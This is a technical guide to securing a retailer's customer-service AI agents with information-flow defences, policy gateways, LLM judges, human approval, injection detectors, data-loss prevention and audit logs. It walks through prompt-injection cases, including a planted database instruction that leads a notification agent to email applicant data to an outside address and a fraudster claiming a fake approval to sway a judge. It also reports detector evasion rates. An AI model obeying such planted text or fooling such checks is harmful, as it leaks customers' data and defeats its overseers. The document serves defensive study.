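Some of this loss is unavoidable. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A rule that stops outsiders' text from triggering payments will block those tasks too, even when the file is a genuine bill.

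Other failures came from GPT-4o's mistakes, such as confusing the names of hidden pieces of text, and stronger models make fewer such mistakes. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on 112 tasks that a coordinating agent shares among four specialists. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers first had to describe the format of every tool's output, because the planning model writes its program before it sees any results. The retailer would have to do the same for its tools.

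Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss in task performance for systems like CaMeL at up to 30% on AgentDojo. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) therefore overstates CaMeL's task performance when it describes it as "comparable" to that of an undefended agent.

Kolluri and colleagues nevertheless argue that the usual comparison, with an undefended agent that can act freely, is unfair to these systems because companies often require a person to approve an agent's consequential actions. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an agent that needed approval for all such actions finished only 24.3% of tasks without help. FIDES finished 50.1%, because it needed approval only when an action failed a policy check. PRUDENTIA, their improved version, finished 59.1% by telling the planning model about the labels and rules so that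 it could avoid refusals.

This argument is strongest for companies that would otherwise check everything by hand. The retailer can instead rely on exact limits on the order, amount and card, which already block the fraudster's six refunds without hiding his text from the model. Information-flow tracking is more useful for an agent that handles several people's data in one task, where a list of permitted calls can't show what an email contains.

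### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can fail when agents work together, even if each agent uses it. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent. They asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

1. The database agent fetched the records. Its planning model never read the planted instruction.
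2. The coordinating agent had the records summarised. Its planning model didn't read the instruction either.
3. The coordinating agent put the summary into its message to the notification agent.
4. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request. Its planning model read the planted instruction and added the outside email to its program.

The retailer would have the same problem if its customer-service agent copied Maria's ticket into a request to the damage-claims agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues fix it with a version called multi-CaMeL, in which an agent sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains or depends on a tool's output.

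They tested this against 949 planted attacks for each of the five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. The separation reduced the completion rate on the 112 tasks by only a further 3.2 points on average. However, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the attacks were probably too weak to show much about the newest models. The tests also used no rules about who may read data, so although they show that multi-CaMeL keeps planted text out of the plan, they don't show whether it prevents leaks.

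### Rules in plain language

Google's gateway can enforce rules written as ordinary sentences. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* gives the example "Allow shipping requests only for addresses that have been previously validated." A company using the gateway doesn't need to label any data or define in code what counts as validation. Google Cloud also recommends such rules for preventing unsafe combinations of tools.

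When the agent's model proposes a tool call, the gateway sends the proposal to a policy engine that uses a language model as a judge. The judge also receives the user's request, the conversation so far, the list of tools and the company's rules. It checks whether the call fits the request and follows the rules. If either check fails, the gateway removes the call from the model's response and gives the agent a reason.

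This works well for rules that depend on meaning. The retailer could write "Don't send a replacement if the customer asked for a refund", which would be hard to express as a comparison of numbers. A manager could read the rule and change it without a programmer.

But a judge's decisions can vary in ways that an exact rule's can't. Google Cloud's *Best practices* advises authors against phrases like "Try to avoid", because the wording affects the result. The judge also reads the conversation, which may include text a fraudster wrote to mislead it.

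One of Google's own examples shows how easily a judge could accept a false claim. A rule forbids marketing campaigns without a manager's approval. The user writes that a vice-president has approved a $50,000 budget, and the engine allows the campaign because the conversation now documents the approval, even though nobody has asked the vice-president. A fraudster could likewise write that Priya had approved his refund. An exact rule would require a record of the approval in a system that he can't edit.

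Google also suggests the rule "Limit account credits to a maximum of $50 per interaction." If the agent gives two credits of $30, the judge has to find the first one in the conversation and add it to the second. It will probably get this right, but nobody can prove that it always will. As worded, the limit also resets with each new interaction.

The judge's token use also adds up. A sample log entry in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* shows one refund decision using 1,859 tokens. At four calls per ticket and 2,000 tickets a day, similar decisions would use about 15 million tokens a day. The engine also doesn't support streaming, so a customer in a live chat can't see the reply as the model writes it.

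The retailer can still safely use a judge as an extra check. Google's plain-language rules don't override its other controls, so a mistaken "allow" can't raise an exact refund limit. A mistaken refusal can still annoy a customer, but the log records the judge's reason for each decision, which helps staff find badly worded rules.

### When to ask a person

Some decisions need a person's judgement. Kaptein and colleagues treat human approval as a step that a rule calls for, instead of a replacement for rules. For example, the retailer's payment rule could have three outcomes:

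| Total refunded on the order, including this request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Up to $100 | Pay |
| Above $100, up to the price paid | Ask a clerk |
| Above the price paid | Refuse |

If 30 of the retailer's 500 daily refunds need a clerk and each takes two minutes to check, checking them adds up to an hour of work a day.

An approval should apply to one exact action. In one of the example policies from Kaptein and colleagues, a high-risk agent may act outside the company if a human approval appears anywhere in its path. Taken literally, this policy lets the agent send every later email in a task once a clerk has approved one. The retailer should tie each approval to a specific order, amount and card, and make it expire after one use.

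The clerk also needs to see where the information came from. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the labels and origin of data, because an attacker can't alter the labels. The gateway, not the agent, should write the request:

```text
Refund $240 to the card used for order 6120

Why you are seeing this:   total is above $100
Price paid:                $240   (payment system)
Already refunded:          $0     (payment system)
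Customer's explanation:    "It leaks from the base"
                           (written by customer, not verified)
```

If the agent wrote this summary, planted text could make it leave out an earlier refund or describe the customer's claim as a fact.

**Approving data instead of actions.** PRUDENTIA can ask a person to approve a piece of text once, instead of each action that follows from it, so an email containing ten tasks needs one approval instead of ten. With the o4-mini model, PRUDENTIA needed about 19 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, compared with about 37 for FIDES. It completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). Each approval also carries more risk, because if the person overlooks a planted instruction in the email, the agent can follow it without asking again. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would catch every attack, so their results measure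 how often people have to decide but don't test how well they do it.

Consent fatigue develops because nearly every request is legitimate. If one in 300 is fraudulent, a clerk who checks 30 a day will see one about every ten days. In between, clicking "approve" without reading gives the right result every time. The retailer could check whether clerks are still reading by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that they should refuse.

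Rules that require approval too often make this worse. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, warn that overloaded staff may also find ways around the system. They recommend tracking how long requests wait, how many each reviewer handles and how many turn out to be unnecessary. In one test of their own system, VeriWeave, two human annotators judged that 80 actions could go ahead without review, but the system sent 30 of them to a person.

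### What tests by a system's own designers can show

VeriWeave Govern is a policy engine that returns "deny", "review" or "allow". A matching "deny" rule always overrides other rules, and an action that no rule covers goes to a person. Some rules also require particular evidence. For example, a software release needs an approved change record, and ten weak documents can't replace it.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested the engine on 60,000 synthetic cases, generated in 30 batches of 2,000. It gave the expected answer in 98.9% of them and never allowed an action it should have stopped. A simpler system based on users' roles was right in 58.6%.

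The expected answers came from another program that used the same ideas about evidence and review as VeriWeave. The high score therefore shows that the engine mostly does what its designers intended, even when the input includes forged signatures or outdated documents. It doesn't show that their rules are right for a real company. The comparison with the role-based system isn't very informative, because that system can't request evidence or a review. Generating more cases from the same program wouldn't help with either problem.

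Synthetic cases are more useful for finding which parts of a system matter. When Mohsenzadegan and colleagues removed the evidence check, VeriWeave wrongly allowed 28.7% of cases. Removing the check for contradictory documents raised the rate to only 0.08%. The retailer could run the same kind of test on its refund rules after each edit.

The test with human annotators used 150 other cases, based on EU and Austrian rules. The researchers had first labelled these cases themselves, and the annotators disagreed with 30 of the labels. In all 30, the researchers had called for a review of an action that the annotators would have allowed. VeriWeave's 30 mistakes were of the same kind, so a test using the researchers' labels would probably have missed them.

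The language model Gemma 4 31B agreed with the annotators in 97% of these cases, compared with 80% for VeriWeave and for versions of the rules in Cedar and another policy language. None of them wrongly allowed an action. This is some evidence that a model can judge ordinary cases well, but it doesn't show how a model handles deception, because Gemma wasn't run on the synthetic test, which contained the attacks. The two annotators agreed on all 150 cases, which suggests that the cases were clearer than many real ones.

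*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy system that acts at five points in CUGA, IBM's open-source agent. It can block a request at the start, add instructions to the prompt, add guidance to tool descriptions, pause for a person's approval and format the final answer. In a demonstration, the first check blocks a request to delete every customer contact. When the researchers simulate a reworded request that gets past that check, the approval step stops the agent before it deletes anything.

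With these policies, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B completed 82.3% of 26 business tasks, up from 49.2%, and used nearly twice as many tokens. These figures measure completed tasks, not prevented violations. In a more detailed test on the same tasks, Shlomov and colleagues used five policies, each written to correct one kind of failure. One specified which tool gave the right count for a question the agent had been getting wrong. Better instructions for known questions should raise the score, but they might not help with new ones.

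None of those five policies used the approval step. Four added instructions to the prompt and one added warnings to tool descriptions, so the model could ignore all five. Shlomov and colleagues say such instructions enforce a required order of steps. A gateway rule would enforce it more reliably by refusing the later call until the earlier one is on record.

The retailer can build a better test from its old tickets. Before anyone sees the engine's answers, two clerks who didn't write the rules could mark what should have happened in 200 of them, including the awkward ones. Someone else could then write new tickets designed to get past the rules, for example by spreading a refund over several days or claiming an approval that nobody gave.

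## Screening prompts, tool responses and outgoing data

Rules about tools limit what a hijacked agent can do. The retailer can also inspect the text that passes through the agent to catch planted instructions before the model reads them and private data before it leaves the company.

### Where to inspect

| Inspection point | What a filter can catch there | Example from the retailer |
|---|---|---|
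| User's prompt | A user's attempt to override the agent's instructions | A message in the live chat |
| Retrieved text, which software copies from documents into the prompt | Planted instructions | A supplier's product manual |
| Tool response | Planted instructions, or private data the task doesn't need | The text of ticket 7731 |
| Tool arguments | Private data on its way out | The body of an email to Maria |
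| Final output | Private data or abusive language | The answer in the live chat |

The same text can reach an agent by different routes. If Maria types her complaint into the live chat, it may be the user's prompt. If she emails it, the prompt is only "handle ticket 7731" and her complaint arrives as a tool response. A filter on user prompts would therefore never inspect the fraudster's ticket. The agent sends its reply to an emailed ticket as an argument to the email tool. Its final output is just a closing note, so a filter on that output would miss the leak in the reply.

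Amazon's screening service, Bedrock Guardrails, can check text at any of these points, but its documentation makes the gap easy to overlook. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines prompt attacks as something in a user's prompt. The filter skips any text that the developer hasn't tagged as user input when the model is called through either of two AWS interfaces. The sample agent code in AWS's *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API* checks the user's message for prompt attacks, but checks tool responses only for violence, hate and two kinds of personal data. A retailer that copied the code would have to add a prompt attack check for its tickets. Google's equivalent, Model Armor, scans user prompts and tool responses when a company attaches it to the gateway.

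### How a classifier recognises planted instructions

An injection classifier is usually a small language model trained on examples of harmless and malicious text. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the system flags any text that scores above a threshold, often 0.5. Small classifiers can read only a limited amount at once, so some systems split a long document, score each part and keep the highest score.

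A larger general-purpose model can do the same job by acting as a judge. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, gave such a model the user's request and one tool response, and asked whether the response was an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. Liu calculated the score from the probabilities of the answers "Yes" and "No". Small changes in the question can greatly change the results. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared four versions of the question on about 10,000 texts. One caught 11% of planted instructions and wrongly flagged 1.4% of harmless texts, while another caught 93% and wrongly flagged 18.9%.

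Having a model look for planted instructions can help, even though a good model should ignore them. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test on web pages, found that models often follow instructions they can recognise as attacks. In 74% of the cases where a model obeyed planted text, the same model had flagged that text when its only task was to look for attacks.

Honest customers can also sound like attackers, for example when they write "Please ignore my last message and refund the old order instead" to a shop. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on harmless text that resembled attacks or discussed security. Two detectors trained specifically on injections flagged 38% and 47% of it. Two general safety classifiers flagged 15% and 18% but caught far fewer attacks. The researchers also trained their own detectors, but raising the threshold didn't solve the problem because about a third of the harmless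 texts those detectors flagged had scores above 0.9.

### What tests of detectors found

Liu's test is the closest to the retailer's situation. He tested 15 open detectors on two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. τ-bench includes customer service for an online shop. Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without a language model, which guaranteed that every response was harmless. He then planted instructions in the data, for example in product names that an outside seller could write, and ran the same calls again.

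These are the results for five of the detectors. The detection rates use thresholds that wrongly flag 1% of harmless responses, and the share of tasks stopped uses each detector's default threshold.

| Detector | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Harmless tasks stopped, AgentDojo | Harmless tasks stopped, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
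| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 17.5% | 67.7% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% | 20.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 69.1% | 80.3% |

A high score on a public test can be misleading. PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks in a third test, BIPIA, but its developers had trained it on more than a thousand examples from that test. Horizon-Labs did best on both sets of agent tasks without training on either, probably because its training data looked like tool responses.

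False alarm rates were more consistent than detection rates. Detectors that flagged many harmless responses in AgentDojo usually did so in τ-bench too. The retailer can easily measure a detector's false alarms by running it on old tickets known to be harmless. The format of a response also affects false alarms. PIGuard gave the message "Password updated." the maximum score of 1.00. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's responses, leaving only the values, PIGuard's false alarms fell from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no change in detection.

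Liu tested no commercial services, so these results don't show how well Model Armor or Bedrock Guardrails would perform. They do show that open detectors have improved. *PromptShield* (January 2025) reported that an earlier version of Meta's Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of attacks while wrongly flagging about 3% of harmless text, and argued that no provider would accept so many false alarms.

Some recent results look better than Liu's but come from small tests. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) found that three models caught 96% to 99% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. The test had only 150 harmless texts, so a filter that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless texts would flag fewer than one of them on average. Attackers who adapt to a filter also get past it more often than fixed tests like these suggest.

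Small classifiers add little delay. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a median delay of 14.3 milliseconds for its model in one setup and 32.75 milliseconds in another, so vendors' speed figures are hard to compare. Large models can be much more expensive than small classifiers. In the *BrowseSafe++* test, screening 1,000 web pages cost between $18.95 and $180.61 with the most capable models, but about $0.18 with a detector on a rented processor. At those prices, screening the retailer's 8,000 tool responses a day would cost at least $150 with the most capable models or about $1.50 with the detector. The actual cost would probably be lower because most tickets are shorter than a web page.

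### Turning a score into a decision

Since June 2026, AWS's gateway rules have been able to use scores from Bedrock Guardrails. Jinno (2026), in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, tested several such rules. A simplified one for the retailer, modelled on his, might look like this:

```text
suppressOutput (
  principal,
  action == Action::"read_ticket",
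  resource == Gateway::"support-gateway"
)
when guardrails {
  PromptAttack(["PROMPT_INJECTION"], [context.output.text])
    .maxConfidenceScore()
    .greaterThan(decimal("0.4"))
};
```

When the agent reads a ticket, the gateway sends the ticket's text to Bedrock Guardrails and receives a score. If the score is above 0.4, the gateway withholds the text from the agent. Otherwise it passes the text on.

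According to AWS, the scores come only in steps of 0.2, so some changes to the threshold have no effect:

| The rule withholds text that scores above | Scores withheld |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 |
| 0.4 (AWS's default for prompt attacks) | 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 and 1.0 |

AWS describes the prompt-attack score as a measure of severity, although the term in the rule language is "confidence score". A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that a text has an 80% chance of being an attack.

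With a higher threshold, a detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks, sometimes many more. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught about 73% of the AgentDojo attacks and wrongly flagged 20% of harmless responses. With the threshold raised until it flagged only 1% of harmless responses, it caught 2.1% of the attacks.

Model Armor lets a company choose a confidence level instead of a number, so it can act only on high-confidence findings, on medium and above, or on all findings. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* says the widest setting may suit prompt injection, where a missed attack is harmful, but elsewhere advises starting at high or medium. It also recommends starting in a mode that only records findings. This is better advice than starting with either setting, because the right level depends on the company's own text.

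Text near the threshold may get different decisions on different days. In Jinno's test of a rule against violent language, the gateway blocked the same Japanese threat three times out of four. The retailer should therefore run each test ticket several times. It must also decide what to do when a filter returns no usable answer. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, one model's detection rate fell to 55% because the system treated answers that were cut short as "harmless".

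Jinno's tests reveal two more risks. He paired his filter with a rule that permits every action, which was reasonable for a demonstration but would undo the retailer's default deny. The second risk is that `suppressOutput` acts only after the tool has run. If it withholds a refund confirmation, the agent may request the same refund again, as it might after a dropped connection. The retailer should use it on tools that read text written by outsiders and leave it off the payment system's confirmations, which contain no such text.

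### Finding sensitive data in outgoing text

Data-loss prevention (DLP) software looks for sensitive data before it leaves the company. It can do so in four ways.

**Patterns** work for data with a fixed form, such as card numbers. The software finds a string of 16 digits and applies a checksum called the Luhn test. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total for a valid card number is a multiple of 10. For the test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the eight undoubled digits add up to 8 and the eight doubled ones to 22, for a total of 30. Only about one random number in ten passes, so the test removes most false alarms from order and tracking numbers.

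Uber uses pattern-matching software to stop employees from pasting passwords and keys into coding agents. The software also checks how random a string looks, since keys usually look more random than words. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 206 of the 212 strings the software flagged (97.2%) were real credentials. The paper doesn't report how many credentials the software missed.

**Labels** mark a whole document, for example as "confidential". A filter that reads the label can stop an agent from attaching the file to an email. It usually can't detect a paragraph copied from the file, and it misses unlabelled files. In Cyberhaven's test of marketing agents, a label check might have caught the 16 runs that published entire confidential files, but probably not most of the other 71 disclosures.

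**Exact matching** compares outgoing text with the company's own data. The retailer could compute a keyed code (an HMAC) for every customer's email address and phone number, then do the same for those in each outgoing email and look for matches. Without a secret key, anyone who obtained the list of codes could recover the phone numbers by computing the code for every possible number. Small differences in spelling prevent a match, so the software must first convert "12 Elm St." and "12 Elm Street" to the same form.

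**Models** recognise sensitive data, such as a name or home address, from its context. Bedrock Guardrails checks for 31 kinds of personal data and returns a confidence score and the position of each finding, so that an application can remove just those characters. Model Armor's basic mode covers only six kinds, including card numbers and US social security numbers, so it would miss an agent emailing one customer's home address to another. The advanced mode lets a company define further kinds of data and redact them.

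Most of these methods can find an address but can't tell whether the recipient is entitled to it. Maria's address can appear in an email to her but not in one to Daniel. Exact matching can enforce this if the retailer records which customer each value belongs to and blocks any email containing another customer's data. A more general method would be to track who is permitted to read the data throughout the task.

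Paraphrased information is much harder to detect than an account number, which stays the same wherever it appears. A sentence in a board paper, "we will close the Leeds store in March", can become "our largest Yorkshire branch won't be trading by the summer", which shares no distinctive words, numbers or labels with the original. A language model could detect that the two sentences mean the same thing, but only if it had the board paper to compare, and it would also flag harmless gossip about shops closing.

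Combined information is harder still to screen, because each piece may be harmless on its own. Suppose 4,000 of the retailer's customers live in one town. Knowing someone's birthday narrows that to about 4,000 / 365 ≈ 11 people. If one customer in 500 bought a certain kettle last month, and the facts are independent, the expected number of other customers who match all three is about 0.02, so the three facts together almost certainly identify one person. Model Armor inspects each prompt and response separately, so it can't connect three facts that the agent discloses in three replies.

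### Why most alerts are false

Malicious text is rare, which affects how the retailer should respond to an alert. Suppose that 100 of one million tool responses are malicious, and that a filter catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 5,000 |
| Passed | 5 | about 994,900 |

The share of alerts that are real is 95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the general formula. If π is the share of texts that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

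share of alerts that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

On a test set where half the texts are malicious, 99.5% of the same filter's alerts would be correct. Published tests often contain a large share of malicious cases. In the eleven that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the cases. In their own experiments, they scored complete records of agents' tasks. If 2% of tasks were attacks, one detector that separated attacks from harmless tasks fairly well would raise 12.2 false alerts for every real one.

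Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few attacks. In the illustration, only 2% of alerts would be real even if detection were perfect, but 16% would be real if the false-alarm rate were 0.05%.

At 8,000 tool responses a day, the retailer would take 125 days to reach a million, with about 40 false alarms a day and a real one on most days. But attacks come in bursts. If a fraudster sent 200 malicious tickets in one day, the filter would raise about 190 real alerts and 39 false ones, so a sudden jump in alerts deserves attention even when a single alert doesn't.

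Uber's experience is more encouraging. Its monitoring system covers more than 10,000 agent sessions a day, and analysts labelled 34% of its alerts as real problems, 17% as the company's own security tests or similar harmless activity, and 49% as false. Most of the real problems involved exposed credentials, which are far more common than attacks. The system had raised no false alarms on 260 harmless benchmark tasks, but that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 1.2%, which would mean about 120 false alarms a day at Uber's volume.

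### Blocking, redacting, quarantining or alerting

If the retailer refused every flagged ticket, about 40 honest customers a day would get no answer. If it only sent alerts, staff would spend 80 minutes a day on false alarms, at two minutes each, and the agent might act on the planted text before anyone looked. Quarantine works better here because the gateway keeps the ticket from the agent and passes it to a clerk, who answers it by hand. About 40 honest customers' tickets a day, 2% of all tickets, would need this handling.

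The best response depends on how reliable the finding is and whether the retailer can undo the harm:

| Finding | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A ticket that probably contains planted instructions | Quarantine | Most of these alerts are false, and a clerk can handle the ticket |
| A card number that a customer typed into a ticket | Redact | The filter knows its exact position, and the agent doesn't need it |
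| Another customer's phone number in an outgoing email | Block | Exact matches are rarely wrong, and nobody can recall the email |
| A ticket with a low injection score | Record only | One such score means little, but several from one sender may matter |

Redaction works less well on planted instructions. A classifier usually scores a whole passage without identifying which words to remove, so the software may delete the part of an honest complaint that explains the problem.

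Uber moved from alerting on credentials to blocking them. Its analysts couldn't keep up with the alerts, and by the time they read one, the credential had often already left the company. Blocking was practical because few of the pattern matches were wrong.

Adding a slower second filter can reduce the clerks' work. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes systems in which a first filter that uses little compute selects texts for a second one to examine but blocks nothing itself. The retailer's second filter would check about 41 responses a day instead of 8,000, but it couldn't catch attacks that the first one missed. When Li and colleagues removed the quick first filter from Uber's system, detection on their benchmark rose from 67% to about 80%, but false alarms rose from none to two and the average delay from 18.5 to 28.1 seconds.

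Even in the illustration, five malicious responses get through, so the retailer still needs its exact rules for refunds.

### The privacy cost of inspection

An inspection service added to prevent leaks can itself leak data, because it has to read private data to find it. If the retailer screens every tool response and email, the service receives customers' complaints, addresses and order histories, including those from the vast majority of tickets, which contain nothing wrong.

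The added risk depends largely on what the service keeps. Google states that Model Armor processes text in memory and discards it afterwards, unless the customer turns on logging. But a company needs logging to use the recording-only mode that Google recommends for a new filter, and the logs may contain pieces of the inspected text. The retailer should set a short retention period for logs from a trial. It should also check where the processing happens. Model Armor can keep processing within a region the customer chooses, while an optional Bedrock setting lets AWS send text to other regions for screening.

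Monitoring AI agents can also mean monitoring the staff who use them. Uber's system collects the prompts that employees write to their coding agents, along with the agents' reasoning and tool calls, and keeps these records for 13 months. Uber removes passwords and keys from the records where it can, lets only security staff read the records, and had its legal and privacy teams review the system before launch. An employee who asks an agent for help with a letter about sick leave may still not expect that a security analyst could read the request a year later.

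The retailer can reduce the exposure by running a small classifier on its own servers. Most of the detectors in Liu's test have fewer than 400 million parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary server. The retailer can also use pattern matching to remove card numbers before sending text to an outside service, and skip screening responses that contain no text written by outsiders, such as refund confirmations. If false alarms are spread evenly across Maria's four tool calls, screening only the ticket and the account lookup would also halve the number of false alarms.

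## Keeping an audit trail that links actions to people

Suppose in January the retailer's finance team questions a $240 refund from November because the coffee machine was never returned. The log lists Tom Walsh as the approver, but Tom says he didn't approve it. A reviewer has to settle this from whatever records the retailer kept at the time.

### The questions and the record that answers them

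The reviewer needs to know who asked for the refund, which agent and version requested it, what the agent had read, which rule applied, who approved it and what changed. No single system holds all of this. Combined from several, the record might look like this:

```text
Trace 4f1c92

Ticket               7904, from Daniel's signed-in account, order 6120
Registry             customer-service-agent 3.2, definition hash 9b2e,
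                     owner Priya Nair
Identity   14:02:10  token t-5521 issued to the agent for ticket 7904
Gateway    14:02:12  read ticket 7904: allowed, text saved as c-118
Gateway    14:02:15  look up account: allowed, result saved as c-119
Gateway    14:02:19  refund $240: ask a clerk (refund rule, version 7)
Approval   14:09:12  Tom Walsh approved $240, order 6120, original card
Gateway    14:09:13  refund $240: allowed under that approval
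Payment    14:09:14  refund r-3307 paid, order total went from $0 to $240
```

The trace identifier in the top line links most of these entries. The agent's application creates it when the task starts and sends it with every tool call, and the gateway and payment system copy it into their own logs. The model should not be able to set the identifier, because planted text could then lead it to file a refund under another customer's ticket.

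Some systems don't accept a trace identifier. An identity provider, for example, may record only the tokens it issues, so the gateway should log each token's identifier, but never the token itself. Log entries can be matched to the registry by the agent's name and version, but only if the registry keeps old versions.

| Missing source | What the reviewer can't establish |
|---|---|
| Ticket system | Who asked, and how the retailer verified the sender |
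| Registry | Which prompt, model and tools made up version 3.2, and who owned it |
| Identity log | Whether the identity provider issued the token for this ticket |
| Gateway log | What the agent had read, which rule applied and which requests the gateway refused |
| Approval record | Who approved the refund, and for what amount |
| Payment log | Whether any money moved |

The payment log is easy to overlook because the gateway also has an entry for the refund, but that entry shows only that the gateway forwarded a request. If the connection dropped, the refund may have failed or gone through twice.

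### Following one email through Microsoft's logs

Microsoft divides agents' sign-ins between logs according to how the agent gets access. Microsoft's documentation and the fields that Graeber identified, in work described below, give this division:

| Access | Sign-in log | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated | Non-interactive user sign-ins | An agent is acting, but the subject is a person |
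| Agent acting as itself | Service principal (software identity) sign-ins | The identity is an agent |
| Agent's user account | Non-interactive user sign-ins | An agent is acting, and the subject is an agent's user account |

The customer-service agent uses all three kinds of access, so its work on one ticket can appear in two logs under three subjects. A user's own sign-in to an agent goes into another log. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that companies' existing alerts don't recognise the new labels for agents, so the retailer could be collecting these entries without anyone looking at them.

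Graeber's *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a post for the security company Red Canary, shows how many log records an investigator has to join. Graeber had an agent send an outside executive an email titled "Here is your invoice" on his behalf, then reconstructed the event from the logs.

1. The email system's log gave the agent's identifier, Graeber's account, the recipient, the subject line and the time. The network address in it belonged to Microsoft, so it didn't show where the request had come from.
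2. He used the token's identifier and a request identifier to find the matching entry in the log of Microsoft Graph, the interface the agent had called. That entry contained the real network address and the agent's permissions.
3. The token's identifier also led him to the sign-in log, which gave the agent's name and blueprint.

The same token identifier has a different field name in each of the three logs. The Graph log has a field with the name that the email log uses, but it was blank in this case. Matching by time would have been unreliable, since the token's timestamp in the email log was exactly five minutes before the sign-in that produced it. The sign-in entry reached the log almost two minutes after the email went out, so an alert that tried to join the logs immediately would have found no matching sign-in.

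No field records that the agent was acting for a user. Graeber had to infer this from two other fields, and he recommends deliberately triggering each kind of sign-in to learn what its entries look like. According to an older Microsoft page of known issues, Graph's activity log doesn't distinguish agents from other software, so the sign-in log is needed to tell them apart.

According to Microsoft, a session identifier links every access token that came from one interactive sign-in. An investigator can use it to widen a search to other actions from the same session, including any the person took without the agent.

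The three entries identify the agent, the user and the email, but they don't include the prompt or anything the agent had read, so they can't show whether Graeber asked for that email or a planted instruction caused it. The retailer has to get that information from the agent's own traces or the gateway.

### What OpenTelemetry records

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines a common format for records of what software does. A trace covers one task, and each step in it is a span with a start and an end. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows an agent's trace with one span for the whole run and a span beneath it for each model call and tool call. Maria's kettle refund, with five model calls and four tool calls, would produce ten spans.

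Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the agent's span can include its identifier, name and version, and an identifier for the conversation. Separate fields record the model the software requested and the model that generated the response. A difference between the two could reveal that the retailer's provider had substituted another model, but these fields wouldn't reveal an update made under the same name.

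Default tracing settings leave out much of what an auditor needs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes recording a tool's arguments and results optional, because they may be sensitive. With those defaults, the trace of the disputed refund would show that the refund tool ran, but not that it refunded $240 on order 6120.

Sampling can lose even more, because companies often save money by keeping only a fraction of their traces. This does little harm when they are looking for slow software, but if the retailer kept one trace in ten, it would probably have no trace of this refund. It should keep every trace that includes a refund or an email, or record those actions in a separate log that isn't sampled.

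TinyFish, a company that writes about the format, points out that the agent fields identify the software that ran, but an auditor also needs to know who authorised it and under what limits. The retailer can add its own fields for the ticket, the rule version and the approver, which its reviewers will understand even though other companies' tools won't be able to interpret them.

A gateway also can't record steps that don't pass through it, such as calls to a local tool. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post for a company that sells a gateway, says the agent's own software has to record those. The trace identifier can then connect the agent's spans to the gateway's, including across MCP, for which OpenTelemetry has draft rules.

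The format is still changing. OpenTelemetry moved its conventions for generative AI into a separate repository in June 2026, and Wang found no official release there by August 21. The retailer should save the version of the conventions with each trace so a reviewer next year can interpret the field names. Adding traces to an agent framework is also slow. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a test in which a team of agents does much of the work and engineers review the result.

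Some vendors now supply traces themselves. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic began a public beta of this feature in October. Before relying on such a feature, the retailer should run one refund and check which of the reviewer's questions can be answered from the trace.

### Detecting changes to the log

Tom's denial raises the possibility that someone edited the approval record. A hash chain can expose such an edit. Each entry gets a hash, computed from its own text and the hash of the entry before it. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues use this formula in their policy engine, where SHA256 is a standard hash function, Rᵢ is the text of entry i and ‖ joins two pieces of data:

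hᵢ = SHA256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ Rᵢ).

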